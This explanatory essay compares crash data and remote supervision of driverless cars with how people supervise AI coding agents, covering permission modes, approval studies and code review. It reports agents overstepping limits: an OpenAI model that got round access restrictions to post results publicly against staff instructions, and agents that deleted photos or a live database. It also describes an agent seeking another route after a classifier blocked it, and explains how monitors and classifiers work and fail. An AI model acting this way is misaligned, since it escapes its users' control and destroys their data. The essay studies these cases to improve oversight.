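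Waymo and IIHS agree closely on the overall reduction in injury crashes, which IIHS put at 81%, but they disagree widely about how often humans crash. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimate only 1.27. Unlike Teoh and colleagues, Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The allowance would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9, so most of the gap must come from other differences, probably mainly in where the miles were driven. Anyone quoting a reduction for a single city should therefore say which human benchmark it uses.

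Some results also rest on very few crashes. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher rate for Waymo than for human drivers in Austin, but Waymo had only two such crashes there. They found no fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo, but at the human rate we would expect only about 1.1 in 50 million miles, and about a third of the time there would be none by chance. Empty cars also lower the injury figures, since 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed had nobody inside.

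Even so, a reduction of about two-thirds is too large to be due to chance, and researchers using different methods have found similar results. These results show that one company's cars crash less than the average human driver on city streets. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and both the IIHS comparison and Waymo's own comparison leave out motorways, where people use Level 2 most. Nobody has compared driverless cars with attentive drivers in modern cars, or with Level 2 cars on the same roads.

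It is also unclear whether other companies could match Waymo. Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise published too little mileage data to calculate a comparable rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the regulator. This comparison can show, for example, whether junction crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars, but not whether a company's cars crash less often overall.

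### The people who remain

A driverless car still depends on people working in an office. In remote driving, an employee steers and brakes the car over a data link. In remote assistance, the car keeps control and the employee answers a question or suggests a path, for example when cones block the lane. Waymo uses remote assistance, which is consistent with an earlier Waymo study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that describes the service as having no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely".

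The US crash database does not separate remote operators from remote assistants. Teoh and colleagues found that it listed all of Cruise's driverless crashes as having a remote operator or assistant and all of Waymo's as having none, although both companies used remote staff. Researchers therefore cannot tell from these records how often remote staff helped prevent a crash or contributed to one.

A remote assistant, like a driver who has just looked up from a book, has to work out what is happening. She usually has more time than the driver because the car can wait at a standstill, so a slow response will probably block the road rather than cause a collision.

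The arrangement also depends on few cars needing help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some first sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived together that staff fell behind, and cars stood still in the road. A company that hires enough remote staff for an average day will have too few whenever one event causes many cars to request help.

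## People supervising software agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as editing files, running commands or using a web browser. Someone who supervises agents is in much the same position as a remote assistant for driverless cars. Both do little of the work themselves, may be responsible for several agents or cars at once, and have to judge situations they haven't followed. Most of the evidence on how well people supervise agents comes from programmers.

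### Levels named after the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names each of its five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User; the agent helps on request | Controls everything |
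| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Can edit or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Agent, which asks for advice and preferences | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Agent, which asks only about obstacles and consequential actions | Can approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

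Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. In their example, an agent helping with a report on generative AI's effect on the US economy could work at any of the five levels with the same model and tools. At Level 1 the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms, while at Level 5 the agent delivers a finished report.

These levels don't match the SAE levels with the same numbers. The approver at agent Level 4 most resembles the fallback-ready user at SAE Level 3, since both may do something else until they are needed. No agent level corresponds closely to SAE Level 2, because Feng and colleagues specify who plans and how the user can step in, but mostly leave open who has to watch the agent between interventions.

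A coding agent may not fit any single level. It can plan a whole task by itself, as at Level 4, yet wait for approval before every command, which is closer to Level 1. The four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens describe such an agent better, because a designer can automate deciding and acting to different degrees.

Competing scales add to the confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the "consultant" at Level 2, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant, at Level 3. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) proposes another scale, from AL0 to AL4.

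Unlike SAE International, Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level of autonomy, by finding the least help it needs to reach a set success rate. But an agent designed to work alone would then get a lower level if it wasn't good enough to succeed alone, so the test would again mix autonomy with capability.

The biggest practical difference from cars is that the user of a coding agent can often change its level of automation in the middle of a task by changing its permissions, whereas the manufacturer fixes the SAE level of a car's feature.

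### One coding task in three modes

A programmer might ask an agent to make a billing program subtract refunds, and then to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). This example is adapted from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which the AI company Anthropic explains its coding agent's permission modes.

She starts with manual approval. The agent reads the code freely, but before it edits a file or runs a command, it shows her the proposed action and waits for her approval. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. She reads the first few prompts carefully, then gets tired of them and writes a rule that lets the agent run any Python program without asking.

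Next she presses a key combination to switch to auto mode. The agent can now edit files within the project without asking. A second AI model, called the classifier, reviews riskier actions, including most commands. The classifier sees her messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it. Auto mode also suspends her Python rule, because a Python program can do almost anything on the computer. The rule applies again if she switches back to manual approval.

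After fixing the refunds, the agent finds old branches on the company's shared server and tries to delete them. The classifier blocks this because her request was vague, the deletion couldn't be undone, and she may have meant only the branches on her own computer. The agent then looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decisions back to her.

This hand-back resembles a takeover request without a time budget. If she is in a meeting, the agent waits, so a slow response only loses her time, whereas in a car it could cause a crash. But when she returns, she has to judge a deletion without having followed the steps that led to it.

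### What the user can get wrong

She may misjudge what the agent is allowed to do. Her Python rule is broader than it looks, and whether it applies depends on the mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules covered whole programming languages, and Anthropic considers such rules practically the same as allowing everything.

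Approval prompts can mislead the person supervising an agent. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

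The person supervising an agent may also not know what it has already done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing. The user found out when a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared.

Finally, the supervisor may think the agent is working when it is stuck or waiting. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that sometimes got stuck in its read-only planning mode and could not change anything until somebody intervened. Its designers removed the mode. A user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) had an agent that presented another version of its plan every time the user pressed "continue".

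These are individual reports, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how common they are.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn was about 45 seconds.

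Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of careful monitoring. In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, the user supplied missing information or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Users who approve each step can also stop the agent by refusing, so interruptions might rise under automatic approval simply because users can no longer refuse. Experienced users may also use automatic approval more because people who like it are more likely to keep using the product.

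### Approvals that catch little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly every request were safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. In a more informative experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them but not what the study measured.

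Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including all but six of those that testers refused. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, a problem related to complacency in which people stop reading what they approve. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. They may have not read it, not recognised the danger, or not cared.

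The testers had no code of their own to lose, so not caring would have been fairly sensible. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 82.2% of surveyed software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Programmers may therefore be more careful with their own projects than the testers were. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026, so independent replication would be valuable.

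The classifier does less well when the danger is less obvious. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran it on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

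Another remedy is for the agent to ask for permission less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure showing 84% fewer prompts when the agent could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. The user then depends on the sandbox instead of her own attention, so somebody has to configure it correctly.

### Checking finished work

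A programmer can also wait until the agent has finished and then check the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 36 people who knew some Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a "silent" defect in the other two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

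Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Most people who missed a defect had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but only 35 produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, through tests aimed at the task's requirements. In one task, which resembled the billing example, the code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In five cases, participants had such evidence but didn't see what it meant.

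These people were more like the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle than like a driver reading her phone, because they were looking but not for the right thing. Professional developers take similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that some treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between them. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It fits the earlier simulator study, in which drivers watched the road more, but only until a failure ended.

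### When reviewers cannot keep up

In most companies, a programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reviews it to catch mistakes before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this step at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

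Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

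The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number approved without comment roughly doubled. If all these figures share the same starting point, then for every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99.

This did not visibly damage the code. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these measures count only problems that somebody noticed and miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues also studied only one company, where developers chose when to start using AI and other things changed at the same time.

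Code from people who run many agents ("fleet operators") may get even less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Colleagues reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of pull requests from fleet operators. Agents explain only part of this gap, because colleagues were already reviewing only about 50% of fleet operators' pull requests in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use.

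### An agent that disregarded its instructions

Better prompts and reviews help when a user is mistaken about her agent, but an agent can also do something its user correctly believes is forbidden. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use of a model that could work alone for long periods. Staff had the model work on a public benchmark, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead, got round the restrictions on outside access and posted its results publicly.

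The staff were not mistaken about what they had permitted, so a clearer display of the agent's permissions would not have prevented the post. Such a display might help the programmer who has forgotten her Python rule. If an agent uses that rule to delete something, it has stayed within its permissions, and she is mistaken about what she allowed. "Clean up old branches" is a third kind of case. The user and the agent can reasonably interpret that instruction differently, so the agent should ask what the user means.

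The staff may instead have been wrong about whether the restrictions would hold, and so about what the agent was able to do. A user who relies on a sandbox needs to know both what the agent is permitted to do and what it is able to do.

It is unclear why the model gave priority to the benchmark's instructions. OpenAI emphasises the model's persistence, since earlier models stopped when they met such restrictions. The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, but doesn't say that this caused the post.

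OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step may look harmless by itself. The monitor can stop the agent and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue. In a small replay of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions. But the out-of-the-loop problem can recur, because the user may have to judge hours of work she has not followed.

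### Does the unsafe valley extend to agents?

Agents differ from cars in ways that could make the valley shallower or deeper. An agent can stop safely almost anywhere and wait, so a user's slow response rarely causes a control deficit. Many of an agent's mistakes are also reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its models' actions were irreversible, though it relied on its own model to classify them. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones. Actions that seem reversible may also not be. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

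But agents can act faster than anyone can intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. One person can also supervise many agents. If each agent asks for approval every two minutes and a careful check takes 20 seconds, six agents take up all of a programmer's time. With a seventh, she has to check less carefully or let requests pile up, as they did for Waymo's remote staff during the power cut.

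None of these studies tests for a valley, in which harm rises as the agent does more and falls again once it no longer needs the user. Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode, which requires less human approval, and auto mode caught more dangerous commands. Manual approval would lie in a valley, despite looking like the cautious choice, if programmers working without an agent did less harm than those who approve each step, but the experiment did not include people working without an agent. Auto mode also adds a second system to check the agent, so the two modes differ in more than how much the person does.

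*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways of supervising an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Some participants approve each action, some let the assistant decide when to ask, and some set standing rules in advance. A person supervises in all three conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether safety improves when nobody has to supervise.

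The idea that the unsafe valley applies to software agents is therefore still a hypothesis. It should be easier to test than the original, because researchers can record every action and let agents fail on isolated computers without endangering anyone. They could compare the harm per task when the same tasks are done in four ways: by people without an agent, by people approving each of an agent's steps, by people supervising an agent with automatic approval, and by an agent left unattended. The participants would need something of their own at stake, which Anthropic's testers did not have.
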